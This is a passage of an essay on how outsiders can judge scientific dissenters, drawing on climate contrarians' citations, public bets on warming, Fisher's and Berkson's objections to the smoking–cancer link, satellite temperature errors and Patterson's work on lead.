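| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group | All, including blogs | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

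The contrarians' widely quoted lead of 49 per cent comes from the first row, and most of it disappears when blogs and smaller news sites are excluded. Among published researchers in mainstream outlets, the scientists were 38 per cent ahead. But the 224 contrarians still received far more attention relative to what they had published, averaging 15.4 media articles per paper, compared with 1.04 for the most cited scientists and 1.66 for a less eminent group of 162 scientists. The totals include hostile mentions, so an article exposing a contrarian's oil funding counts as much as one that quotes him as an authority.

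Coverage can influence readers even when it is balanced. Cook and colleagues gave some of their 714 American participants a mock news article that set contrarian scientists beside mainstream ones. On average, those readers estimated scientific agreement on human-caused warming at 64 per cent, while people who hadn't seen the article estimated 69 per cent, a barely statistically significant difference. Readers who had first learned how the tobacco industry staged a false debate estimated 70 per cent.

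### Repeating the analysis

A long list of papers doesn't show that any of them is sound. Rasmus Benestad, a Norwegian climate scientist, and his colleagues checked contrarian papers by redoing their calculations. They released an early version of the study, *Agnotology* (Benestad 2013), for open review, with free software for demonstrating the analyses. The final study, published in 2015, covered 38 papers. Sustainable Brands quotes Benestad as saying that the team began with the hypothesis that each paper was valid and then tried to disprove it.

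Nuccitelli, a co-author, writes in *A new paper finds common errors among the 3% of climate papers* that the most common fault was leaving out inconvenient data. For example, a 2011 paper by Humlum and colleagues explained climate change by natural cycles, but Salon's *Listen up, Ted Cruz* (2015) reports that they ignored thousands of years of data that didn't fit. This matters because anyone can match a stretch of past temperatures by adding together enough cycles of different lengths. The cycles have to be tested against years that weren't used to choose them.

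The abstract, which Desdemona Despair reprints, lists several other faults. Some authors hadn't tested their models properly, so their results held only for one set-up. Others used unsuitable statistics or incomplete physics. Some presented false choices, which might mean treating evidence that the sun affects the climate as evidence that carbon dioxide doesn't.

In a passage quoted by ScienceAlert, Benestad explains that the team deliberately chose the most visible contrarian papers, so the study would be severely flawed as statistics. He doesn't claim to have measured how often contrarian papers are wrong. The study also had no comparison group of mainstream papers, which contain mistakes too, so it can't show how many of those would have held up under the same scrutiny.

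Nuccitelli also observes that contrarian papers contradict one another. If three papers each attribute most of the recent warming to a different natural cause, at least two of them must be wrong. An outsider can spot this contradiction without redoing any calculations, but it doesn't show whether the remaining paper is right.

The team also had trouble with peer review. In the blog post *Let's learn from mistakes*, Benestad says one critical reviewer was an author of a paper the team had criticised. If so, reviewers can delay criticism of dissenters as well as dissenting papers.

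### Judging the claims without their labels

Someone who thinks climate science is biased could dismiss most of this evidence, because climate scientists wrote the papers, decided whom to cite and, in Benestad's study, judged their opponents' work. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and three colleagues, including Benestad, therefore used judges who had no stake in the answer and didn't know what they were judging.

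Lewandowsky describes a simple method in *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate* (Shaping Tomorrow's World). The team chose six typical contrarian claims about climate data, relabelled the data as invented economic or population trends, and reworded the claims to match. Economists and statisticians rated these statements, along with reworded versions of mainstream scientists' statements about the same data.

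The experts rated the mainstream statement as more correct in every case, according to Skeptical Science. They found most of the contrarian statements wrong or misleading, and therefore unsuitable as policy advice. One contrarian claim was that the amount of ice in 2009 had returned to its 1989 level, which was true only for April.

In an earlier test, which Skeptical Science also describes, researchers showed economists global temperatures labelled as agricultural output. They asked the economists about a contrarian's statement that warming had stopped, changing only the words that would have revealed the subject. The economists rejected the statement.

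These ratings are less open to the charge of bias than citation counts are. If climate scientists ignored dissenters out of groupthink, or to protect their grants, the dissenters would have few citations whether or not their claims were sound. By Goldman's arithmetic, rejection by such a field would be almost no evidence against those claims. An economist who thinks she is looking at crop yields has no reason to protect climate science, so if she finds a claim misleading, the most likely reason is that it doesn't fit the graph.

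The researchers still chose the graphs. HotWhopper (2016) reports Jonathan Jones's objection that the problem lay in the data they started with. Lewandowsky replied that web searches and a separate experiment with climate experts had shown the six scenarios to be typical of contrarian arguments. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the team picked weak claims, but a less complete one to the objection that a different set of measurements would have been fairer. Letting contrarians submit their own best claims and data would answer both complaints.

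Judges who don't know what a graph represents can't say what caused the trend, so they could reject a claim that warming had stopped, but not a claim that the sun caused the warming. Researchers also can't tell from the results whether anyone was insincere, since an honest person can pick a convenient month without noticing. But unlike a search for private memos, a test like this can be run during the dispute.

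### Charles Keeling's neglected papers

Important work can go uncited for decades. In March 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The concentration was then about 315 parts per million, and by 2015 it had passed 400. The graph of that rise, the Keeling curve, is now among the best-known evidence in climate science.

Marx, Haunschild and colleagues (2017), in *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research*, found that scientists rarely cited Keeling's 1960 paper before the 2000s. By January 2017 it had 182 citations in the Web of Science database, and eight of the papers that cited it had been cited more often. His 1976 paper, the first to present the full curve, attracted some attention until about 1985 and then little until about 2000. Most of the other early climate papers they examined also gained recognition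 slowly.

Marx and colleagues suggest three reasons for the neglect of the paper behind the Keeling curve. Average temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell between 1940 and 1980, so few people took greenhouse warming seriously. Repeated measurement also looked like routine work, and funding agencies tried every few years to stop paying for it. Finally, scientists often mention the Keeling curve without citing the paper. This habit can't explain the early neglect, since Marx and colleagues found no book that used the phrase "Keeling curve" before 1987.

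Anyone who ranked climate scientists by citations in 1970 would have badly underrated Keeling, even though he wasn't a dissenter and there is no sign that journals shut him out. But he would have been easy to tell apart from the 162 contrarians in Petersen's study who had no indexed climate papers, because he had published his measurements in a scientific journal. In 1963, when his programme nearly closed for lack of money, an official deciding whether to support it would have learned much more from reading his 1960 paper than from counting its citations.

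## Does willingness to bet on a forecast reveal sincerity?

A publication record shows what work someone has done, but not whether he believes what he tells the public. Some climate scientists tried to find out by offering contrarians a bet. A bet can be a costly signal, meaning an act that is expensive for someone who doesn't believe what he says. Telling a newspaper that the planet will cool costs nothing. But if a man who says this privately gives cooling a 5 per cent chance, and he stakes $10,000 on it at even odds, he should expect to lose $9,000, because 0.05 × 10,000 − 0.95 × 10,000 = −9,000. A man who thinks cooling is as likely as warming would expect to break even.

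Anyone can convert odds into a probability. Someone who wins W if temperatures fall and loses L if they rise breaks even when:

chance of a fall = L ÷ (W + L)

An expert who takes a bet on a forecast presumably thinks the chance is at least as high as the odds imply. An expert who declines presumably thinks it is lower, unless they had another reason to decline. A stated probability can also be converted into odds. In 2013 the IPCC was at least 95 per cent confident that people had caused more than half of the warming since 1951. The statistics blog StatsChat (2013) translated this as advice not to bet against a human cause without getting better odds than 19 to 1.

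### Richard Lindzen's terms

In November 2004 the magazine *Reason* reported that Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would bet that global temperatures would be lower in 20 years' time. James Annan, a British climate modeller working in Japan, offered to take the other side. According to a *Nature* report reprinted in Climate Crocks' *Climate Deniers Lose 10k Bet on Global Cooling* (2018), Annan said that Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1. Lindzen would win $10,000 if temperatures fell and pay only $200 if they rose, so he would break even at this chance of cooling:

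200 ÷ (10,000 + 200) ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent

*Betting on climate change* (Annan, 2005) uses the IPCC's forecast to put the chance of cooling at roughly 10 per cent, half of it to allow for a badly timed volcanic eruption. At that figure, Lindzen's side of the bet had an expected value of 0.10 × 10,000 − 0.90 × 200, or $820, so even someone who trusted the IPCC would have wanted Lindzen's side. Grist quotes Annan as remarking that Lindzen claimed cooling had a 50 per cent chance but that his "wallet thinks it is a 2 percent shot".

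In Reason's *Betting on Climate Change*, Lindzen says the magazine misquoted him. The reporter's notes agreed with what he had printed, but the reporter concluded that he must have misheard. Lindzen said that he thought the odds were about 50-50, and that he would be tempted to bet if someone gave warming much higher odds. If so, 50 to 1 may have been an opening bid, since someone who gives cooling an even chance would still want the best odds he could get. Asking for 50 to 1 shows only that he thought the chance of cooling was at least 2 per cent, while refusing 5 to 1 would have revealed far more about what he believed.

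Lindzen later proposed different terms, under which he would win $10,000 if the world warmed by less than 0.2 degrees Celsius over the 20 years and Annan would win $5,000 if it warmed by more than 0.4 degrees. Anything in between would cancel the bet. Annan expected about 0.3 degrees, which gave each man the same chance of winning, so he would have lost $2,500 on average if the bet wasn't cancelled. But *Reason* gave the models' forecast as 0.3 degrees per decade, or 0.6 over 20 years. With that forecast and Annan's margin of error, Annan would have had about an 87 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of losing. So the two sides were partly arguing about what mainstream scientists had predicted. The IPCC's near-term forecast was 0.1 to 0.2 degrees per decade, though Annan's article had also said 0.3 until an editor corrected it.

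The talks ended after Annan suggested tying the payment to hundredths of a degree and Lindzen asked how anyone could measure the planet's temperature so precisely. The 20-year period ended in 2024, the warmest year on record, so Lindzen would have lost the original bet.

### The $10,000 bet

Annan had trouble finding an opponent. Rampton, writing for PR Watch, lists seven other people who turned him down: Pat Michaels, Chip Knappenberger, Piers Corbyn, Myron Ebell, Zbigniew Jaworowski, Sherwood Idso and William Kininmonth. Ebell, who worked at a Washington think tank, also refused a £5,000 bet with the writer George Monbiot, saying he had four children to put through university.

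Knappenberger gave his reasons in a comment on Annan's article. He wrote for *World Climate Report*, which had offered a bet in 1998 about the next ten years, and he complained that Annan wanted to join halfway through at the original odds. He proposed an even-money bet instead, which he would win if the world warmed by 0.25 degrees per decade or less over the next 20 years and lose if it warmed by 0.40 or more. This was a clear forecast but not a bet against the IPCC, whose own near-term forecast was in the range where he would win. The climate scientist Gavin (2021), in *Don't climate bet against the house*, gives the warming rate from 2001 to 2020 as 0.23 degrees per decade.

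In June 2005 Annan's list of people who had refused also included Galina Mashnich, a solar physicist in Irkutsk. By August she and her colleague Vladimir Bashkirtsev had agreed to bet, so a refusal may only mean that nobody has offered the right terms yet. They believed that the sun controls global temperatures and expected it to become less active. The bet compared average surface temperatures in 1998–2003 and 2012–2017, using the US National Climatic Data Center's figures. Annan would pay $10,000 if the later period was cooler, and the Russians would pay him the same amount if it was warmer.

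According to ohbwaa's *Climate bets*, the earlier years averaged 0.30 degrees above the 1971–2000 level and the later ones 0.55. Annan won easily, even though the earlier period included the exceptionally hot year of 1998. But Bashkirtsev refused to pay and Mashnich didn't answer emails, according to a blog post by Annan quoted on Slashdot. Waldman (2018), in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, reports that Bashkirtsev instead wanted a new bet, for $100,000 over another eight years. Annan declined because he did not expect to be paid.

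The failure to pay makes it harder to tell what the two physicists believed in 2005. A bettor who never intends to pay risks only his reputation. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance he would pay after losing, a loss would cost him $1,000 on average instead of $10,000. He would then break even if the chance of cooling were 1,000 ÷ (10,000 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. Nobody has shown that Mashnich and Bashkirtsev planned this. They may have meant what they said in 2005 and decided only in 2018 not to pay.

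In an online discussion of another bet, Annan (2005) noted that gambling debts can be hard to enforce and suggested a contract that would bind both parties' estates. A simpler remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes until the result is known. The Long Bets Foundation does this and gives the winnings to charity, according to *Reason*. Gavin argues that without escrow, bets can't be used to tell good faith from bad if people are willing to be known as defaulters.

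### What a lost bet shows

James Hansen offered even money that one of the next three years would be the warmest on record, and Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, bet $100 against him. Gavin dates the bet to 1989, while Meadows (1991) puts the offer in the summer of 1990. The year 1990 set the record, and Ellsaesser paid the following January. But he did not change his mind about global warming, saying of Hansen, "I think he lucked out."

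In *Breaking Recent Global Temperature Records*, the economist Bassett calculated the chance that the global temperature record set in 1988 would be broken within three years. The result depended heavily on his assumptions about how temperatures behave.

| | Each year is independent of the last | Warm years tend to follow warm years |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term trend | 6% | 65% |
| Steady warming | 37% | about 75% |

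If the years are independent, a record is about six times as likely with steady warming as without it, so Hansen's win was good evidence of a trend. But the oceans lose heat slowly, which makes warm years cluster. If we account for that, a record is only about 1.15 times as likely with steady warming (75 ÷ 65), so the win was almost no evidence of a trend. Bassett used a single temperature series, but Meadows reports that Hansen had agreed to a stricter test, a record in three separate measurements, so his chances were probably lower than the table suggests.

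Comparing single years also makes a bet noisy. The physicist Lubos Motl offered to bet on cooling over ten years if he got odds of 8 to 1 and the bet used one year at each end. Annan worked through this offer in julesandjames' *Betting update* (2005), a post on his blog. Temperatures were rising by about 0.17 degrees per decade, and individual years scattered around that trend with a standard deviation, or typical distance, of 0.09 degrees. The difference between two years scatters more widely:

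√2 × 0.09 ≈ 0.13

So even if warming continued, there was about a 10 per cent chance that a given year would be cooler than the one ten years before. A bet at 8 to 1 breaks even if the chance of winning is 11 per cent, so Motl's terms were roughly fair if the mainstream forecast was right. Using five-year averages reduces the scatter to about 0.06 degrees and the chance of cooling to less than 1 per cent. Motl would not negotiate on that basis. He replied that he had made the offer because most people who warned about warming, though not Annan, had "completely childish ideas about statistics".

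The $10,000 bet was much less noisy because it compared six-year averages 14 years apart. By Annan's method, the existing trend implied a rise of 0.24 degrees, with a scatter of about 0.05, so Mashnich and Bashkirtsev had almost no chance of winning unless the warming stopped. The recorded rise was 0.25 degrees.

Annan chose worse terms in 2008, when he made a £100 bet with David Whitehouse, an astrophysicist and former BBC science editor, on the BBC radio programme *More or Less*. Annan bet that there would be a new warmest year by 2011, and Skeptical Science's *Lessons from the Whitehouse-Annan Wager* reports that he put the chance at 87.5 per cent. They had agreed to use HadCRUT3, a British dataset in which 1998 was still the record at the end of 2011, so Annan lost. He would have won with either of the two main American datasets. Hunt (2012) explains in *How the BBC’s More or Less confused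 the realities of climate change* that HadCRUT3 ran too cool because of how it dealt with missing data near the poles.

Someone who gives himself an 87.5 per cent chance of winning should expect to lose one such bet in eight, so Annan's loss is weak evidence about his honesty or the climate. In julesandjames' *Whitehouse bet* (2012), Annan thought it more revealing that Whitehouse refused to repeat the bet for another four years. But Whitehouse did say he would accept records set in more than one year and more than one standard deviation above the trend of the previous ten years. That was a harder test for Annan, though not an absurd one, since someone who thinks temperatures have levelled off can still expect an occasional record.

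People who warn about climate change also lose bets. The climate writer Joe Romm lost one about how soon the Arctic would be essentially free of ice in summer. His opponents were Annan and two others who accepted that the world was warming but thought forecasts like his were exaggerated. The bet suggests that Romm believed what he was saying, although Gavin notes that nobody had paid out by February 2021.

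### When people have other reasons to bet or refuse

Refusing a bet may just be prudent. Suppose each doubling of a person's savings gives him the same extra satisfaction, a common assumption in economics. If he has $20,000, he should not stake $10,000 at even odds unless he is at least 63 per cent sure of winning. If he has $1 million, he needs to be only slightly more than 50 per cent sure to take the same bet. Ebell's four children were therefore a reasonable excuse for not risking £5,000, but he could still have proposed a bet of £50.

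Rahmstorf, Mann and colleagues (2008) offered a bet to the climate scientist Noel Keenlyside and his team, who had forecast cooling. One reader objected that losing would hurt poorer people more. Keenlyside's team didn't take the bet, but this was no reason to doubt their sincerity, because they had already risked their reputations by publishing a forecast that anyone could check.

A company, by contrast, can easily afford to lose. If delaying regulation is worth millions to a firm, a lost $10,000 bet is cheap advertising. A reader of Annan's article pointed out that it could even make sense for a big emitter to lose a billion dollars in a betting market if this kept the market's warming forecast low and held off regulation.

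Bettors can also hedge privately. E&E News reports that the economist Chris Hope bet two contrarians £1,000 each in 2011 that 2015 would not be cooler than 2008, then made the opposite bet with Annan. If 2015 was warmer, Hope would collect £2,000 and pay Annan £666. If it was cooler, he would pay £2,000 and collect £3,333 from Annan. He stood to gain about £1,330 either way, so his bet with the contrarians is no evidence of what he expected. Annan risked £3,333 to win £666, which suggests that he put the chance of a cooler year below 17 per cent.

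Long bets also have simpler problems, because bettors can die or forget the bet. A reader of Gavin's article had made a Swedish bet with four five-year stages, and each man had won one when the reader's opponent died. Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* describes a bet on whether a nuclear attack would kill ten or more people anywhere before late October 2021. Chris Koresko would receive $100 if it happened and pay $25 if it didn't, so he would break even at a probability of 20 per cent. He lost, and had to remind the winner of the bet. They had also agreed to cancel it if either man died, so the odds covered only attacks that both would survive.

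Someone who bets that AI will cause human extinction can't collect if he is right, whatever the odds. His opponent could pay him in advance, giving him $100 now in return for $200 in ten years if humanity survives. But he would owe almost the same amount, $197, on a ten-year loan of $100 at 7 per cent interest, so accepting the offer would reveal very little about what he believes.

### Asking what would change someone's mind

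An outsider can apply a weaker test, which needs no money or opponent, by asking a dissenter what finding would change his mind. Mashnich and Bashkirtsev had at least named the temperatures that would count against them and the date when the result would be known. For decades, the tobacco companies called the link between smoking and lung cancer an open question without ever saying what evidence would settle it. A company that sincerely thought so in 1954 could have promised to accept the link if people who quit smoking got less lung cancer than people who continued. R. A. Fisher, an adviser to the industry, at least proposed a rival explanation that others could test.

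A good bet is on a result that somebody could obtain within a few years and that bears on the disputed claim. Many climate bets fail the second requirement because they settle whether temperatures rose but not why. Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2015), in *Betting strategies on fluctuations in the transient response of greenhouse warming*, compared average temperatures over successive 15-year periods. On that measure, a bet on a rise would have won every year since 1970. Skeptical Science's *Betting against global warming is a sure way to lose money* notes that it would also have won every year from 1910 to 1940, when greenhouse gases had much less effect. Someone can therefore lose a temperature bet and still deny that people caused the warming.

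The blogger Pierre Gosselin lost a charity bet that 2011–2020 would be no warmer than the decade before. He paid, then bet $100 on the next decade. Daily Kos' *Losing Climate Bet Will Only Reinforce Pierre Gosselin's Denial* (2020) quotes him as writing that if he lost again he "might have to concede" a significant human role. This is a weak concession, since it is ten years away and "might" doesn't commit him to anything. But paying and betting again suggests that he believes what he says.

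Like Ellsaesser, the biologist Paul Ehrlich was unwilling to learn from losing a bet. Ehrlich, who warned that growing populations would run short of resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive during the 1980s. Their prices fell, and he paid Simon $576.07. According to Meadows, Ehrlich then said that the bet didn't mean anything and that he was more worried about the planet's declining capacity to absorb human damage. Asking Ehrlich and Ellsaesser beforehand what they would concede if they lost might have shown that neither had bet on anything that would change his mind.

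Dissenters can easily fake an answer when asked what result would change their minds. An insincere dissenter can name a reasonable-sounding result and then find fault with it when it arrives. Honest scientists may also be unable to name one decisive finding, because their view rests on many small pieces of evidence. Putting the answers on record and asking the majority the same question helps. For example, a climate scientist might say she would doubt the forecasts if the average temperature over 15 years fell below that of the previous 15 years without a large volcanic eruption to explain it. If the disputed danger is a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to collect on a bet, each side can still say what smaller events it expects to see first.

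## Which dissenters proved right, and could it have been told in advance?

Some dissenters say beforehand what result would count against them. R. A. Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics, did so in the dispute over smoking. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he said that a strong association between inhaling and lung cancer would fit the theory that smoke causes the disease, and that no association, or a negative one, would mean rejecting that simple theory. Fisher was wrong about smoking, but other scientists who contradicted established opinion were right, for example about lead and stomach ulcers. Observers had to judge all of them before the disputes were settled.

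### Fisher and the inhalers

Fisher joined the argument in the summer of 1957. Britain's Medical Research Council had just advised the government that smoking caused much of the rise in lung cancer, and the *British Medical Journal* wanted "all the modern devices of publicity" used to make the public understand this. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, an American study group with members from the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society had called the evidence conclusive beyond a reasonable doubt.

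Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, replied that the early studies justified more research but hadn't settled anything. He accepted that smoking might cause cancer, but thought the irritation of an early, unnoticed cancer might instead make people want to smoke, or some people's genes might give them both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer.

Fisher took his most awkward evidence from his opponents' own study, Doll and Hill's 1950 comparison of 709 lung cancer patients with 709 other patients. Doll (2002) recalls in *Proof of Causality* that 62 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, against 67 per cent of the other smokers. Fisher later obtained the original counts and compared men who smoked similar amounts. In *Inhaling*, Fisher (1959) calculated that the sample should have contained about 445 inhalers with cancer if inhaling made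 no difference. It contained 399, a gap that chance would produce about once in a hundred times. He asked why the Medical Research Council hadn't told smokers that they could protect themselves by inhaling.

This was a real anomaly, but Doll and Hill had published a possible answer in 1952. In their larger dataset, smokers who inhaled had fewer cancers in the large airways and more at the edges of the lungs. That could make biological sense, since inhaling changes where smoke settles, although nobody yet knew exactly where the droplets went. Doll says Fisher relied on the 1950 paper and ignored these later figures. Fisher also ignored the results of Doll and Hill's study of British doctors, while complaining that its questionnaire had left out inhaling.

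The dispute reached Parliament in July 1959, when a member asked why the council had suppressed the figures. The minister answered that it had suppressed none (Hansard, 1959).

### Fisher's twins

Fisher also looked for evidence that genes influence smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he used German data on male twins. Smoking habits clearly differed in 12 of 51 identical pairs (about a quarter) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (about half).

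A critic in the *New Scientist* suggested that identical twins have similar smoking habits because they copy each other. Within weeks, Fisher (1958) replied in *Cancer and Smoking* that 23 of 27 identical pairs who had grown up apart had similar smoking habits, compared with 21 of 26 pairs who had grown up together. This was a good reply to that specific objection, and *The Spectator* wrote that Fisher had at last turned "defence into attack".

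The twins gave Fisher evidence that genes influence smoking, but his argument also required the same genes to cause lung cancer, and he had no evidence of that. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes the epidemiologist Paul Stolley's complaint that Fisher never organised any study to find out.

The size of the risk was another problem, which the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues explained in 1959. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers carry it, then:

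smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = [1 + s(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + n(k − 1)]

If a gene alone explained why smokers get more lung cancer than non-smokers, the ratio of the two groups' cancer rates couldn't exceed the ratio of the shares carrying the gene, however much the gene raised the risk. So if smokers get nine times as much lung cancer, the gene must be at least nine times as common among them. A gene that 20 per cent of non-smokers carry couldn't explain the difference, because at least 180 per cent of smokers would have to carry it.

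Genes also change too slowly to explain an epidemic that had developed within fifty years. Fisher accepted this but said he had never expected the genetic theory to explain the increase. He thought smoking couldn't explain it either, because women's smoking had risen faster than men's while men's lung cancer had risen faster than women's. He had overlooked the delay between starting to smoke and getting cancer. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, notes that few men smoked cigarettes before the First World War and few women until about 30 years later. Women's lung cancer rose later too, and by 1987 it was killing more American women than breast cancer. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* says that time trends like these led scientists to reject the genetic theory in the 1950s.

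The most direct test of whether smoking causes lung cancer is to compare identical twins of whom only one smokes, and it took decades. In *Smoking and mortality*, a Swedish study with 21 years of follow-up, four of the smoking twins in such pairs died of lung cancer and none of their non-smoking twins did. If smoking were harmless, all four deaths would still occur among the smokers by chance one time in 16.

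*Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, by Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, used far more data, from 115,407 Nordic twins. In 3,274 identical pairs, one twin had smoked and the other never had. One twin developed lung cancer in 40 of these pairs, and in 35 of them it was the smoker. If smoking made no difference, the chance that it would be the smoker in at least 35 of the 40 pairs would be less than one in a million. The smoking twin's risk was 5.4 times the other's, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.0. Among fraternal pairs the ratio was 5.0. If Fisher had been right, the ratio should have been about 1 among identical twins and higher among fraternal twins.

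He was right that genes matter, though. Hjelmborg and colleagues put the genetic share of the differences in susceptibility to lung cancer among current smokers at 29 or 41 per cent, depending on the model. Geneticists have found a stretch of DNA associated with both smoking and lung cancer. But *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* found no such association with lung cancer in people who had never smoked, so this region probably affects cancer risk mainly by affecting how people smoke.

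It's harder to say how far Fisher's interests shaped his views. Stolley, in *When Genius Errs*, thinks Fisher's tobacco industry consultancy and his own smoking may both have influenced him. The author's note, preface and acknowledgements of Fisher's 1959 pamphlet, *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, do not mention the consultancy. The historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was naive, unlike the cigarette executives, who had seen much more of the evidence. Doll repeats a story from the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who visited Fisher shortly before Fisher's death in 1962. Bodmer said Fisher had come to accept smoking as a "co-factor" in lung cancer and planned to say so publicly. The story is second-hand and reached print 40 years later, but if it is true, Fisher's dissent was genuine.

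### Berkson's hospital patients

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, had a better-founded objection. In 1946 he had shown that two things unrelated in the general population can appear related among hospital patients.

Suppose a disease strikes smokers and non-smokers equally and sends 20 per cent of its victims to hospital. Smokers also have a separate 10 per cent chance of being admitted with a bad cough. Researchers compare these patients with people who have a more painful disease, which sends 80 per cent of its victims to hospital and is also unrelated to smoking.

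| | Smokers in hospital | Non-smokers in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First disease | 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28% | 20% |
| Comparison disease | 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 82% | 80% |

The odds ratio among the patients is (28 ÷ 20) ÷ (82 ÷ 80), or about 1.4, so smoking appears to raise the odds of the first disease by more than a third.

Doll and Hill had taken their patients from hospitals, so the objection applied to them. They could rule out some kinds of bias. For example, they had interviewed patients wrongly suspected of having lung cancer, whose smoking habits were no different from those of other patients without the disease. If sick people had exaggerated their smoking, or interviewers had been swayed by expecting lung cancer patients to smoke heavily, this group should have looked like the cancer group. Berkson's bias was also too small to explain the figures. Nearly everyone with lung cancer went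 to hospital, which left little room for selection, and the risk they had found was many times higher in smokers.

The surest way to answer the objection that hospital patients aren't typical was to study people outside hospitals. By the mid-1950s two large studies, one of British doctors and one of American men, had recorded people's smoking habits and then tracked who died. Smokers again had far more lung cancer. In 1958 Berkson replied that volunteers aren't typical either, since people who are already ill tend not to join. But this bias should fade over the years as the healthy volunteers fall ill like everyone else, and the association with smoking didn't fade.

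He also suspected a fault in the method because smokers died more often of so many different diseases, and he thought a single habit was unlikely to cause them all. Later research found that smoking does cause many of them. Tobacco smoke contains thousands of chemicals, so there was never a strong reason to expect it to cause only one disease.

Berkson's statistical work was better than his judgement of the evidence, since he was still publishing doubts about the link between smoking and disease in 1963. But epidemiologists still check their studies for what they call Berkson's bias, and his criticism strengthened the case against smoking because it was one reason researchers relied on studies that followed people forward in time.

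### A satellite record with hidden errors

John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, brought new data to the climate dispute. In March 1990 they published a temperature record for the lower atmosphere based on microwave readings from satellites. The record showed no obvious trend from 1979 to 1988, and longer versions showed little warming through most of the 1990s, while thermometers on the ground showed clear warming.

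Their doubts about the surface record were reasonable at first. Satellites cover almost the whole planet, including the oceans, where there were few weather stations. Weather balloon readings also seemed to match the satellite readings.

But the satellites had problems too. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the research company Remote Sensing Systems, pointed out that air resistance was gradually lowering the satellites' orbits. This changed the angle at which the instruments viewed the atmosphere and produced a false cooling. Correcting for it changed the trend from a fall of 0.05 degrees Celsius per decade to a rise of 0.07. Christy and Spencer accepted the effect but made other corrections that cancelled much of it.

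In 2005 Wentz and his colleague Carl Mears found another error. The satellites also drift, passing over a given place a little earlier or later in the day each year. Analysts have to correct for this because afternoons are warmer than evenings, and Christy and Spencer had applied part of the correction in the wrong direction. They acknowledged the mistake and thanked their critics, and their trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12 degrees per decade. The following year Christy co-wrote a US government report which concluded that the global surface and satellite records no longer conflicted.

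It had taken 15 years. Christy and Spencer had published regularly and in enough detail for rivals to find their errors, and the two men corrected them, as scientists should. But both kept their broader scepticism and went on arguing that climate models exaggerate the warming. Their record still shows less warming than the one from Remote Sensing Systems, at about 0.15 degrees per decade compared with more than 0.2.

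### Lead

In the dispute over lead, the industry paid for the established view. The chemist Thomas Midgley discovered in 1921 that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and within a few years workers at the plants that made the additive had died of lead poisoning. In 1925 Robert Kehoe, the physician who advised the manufacturers, held that anyone who thought leaded petrol dangerous had to prove harm with hard facts, and that the industry would regulate itself until they did. Nriagu (1998) describes this approach in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of “Show Me the Data”*. For decades, most of the evidence came from Kehoe's own laboratory, which the lead and car industries supported.

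The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* summarises his position that lead occurs naturally, that people had evolved with it, and that small amounts below a threshold did no harm. Dozens of his studies appeared to support this.

Clair Patterson was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, not a doctor. Mental Floss' *The Most Important Scientist You’ve Never Heard Of* recounts that he worked on the atomic bomb and then found the true age of the Earth. To calculate it, he had to measure traces of lead in rock, and he discovered that lead from the air was contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out.

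In September 1965 Patterson published a paper arguing that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". According to Caltech, the prevailing view was that people took in roughly equal amounts of lead from nature and industry. Patterson estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. The Oxford Lead Symposium, which also cites his later work, gives a figure of 600 times.

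Patterson's main insight was that Kehoe had confused typical lead levels with natural ones. If everybody in a study has breathed exhaust fumes or eaten from lead-soldered cans, even the people with the least lead have far more than their ancestors did, so Kehoe could not have noticed the mistake by comparing Americans with one another. In a comparison that Caltech published, a person in an uncontaminated environment took in about 1 microgram of lead a day from food, and a person in a contaminated one took in 20.

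Others could also test Patterson's claim, because if it was right, old ice would contain much less lead than new snow. He collected samples in Greenland and Antarctica, and in 1969 he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had increased at least 200-fold since about 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

Clair Patterson's critics complained that a geochemist had no business writing about medicine. He lost a contract with the US Public Health Service and a grant from the American Petroleum Institute, and in 1971 a National Research Council panel on lead in the air left him out. The government began limiting lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it damaged the new catalytic converters. Between 1976 and 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the decline in leaded petrol use. A full ban for road vehicles came in 1996.

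Patterson had shown how much lead people carried. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, measured what it did to children. He collected baby teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. None had obvious lead poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests, and their teachers, who didn't know the lead levels, found them more distractible.

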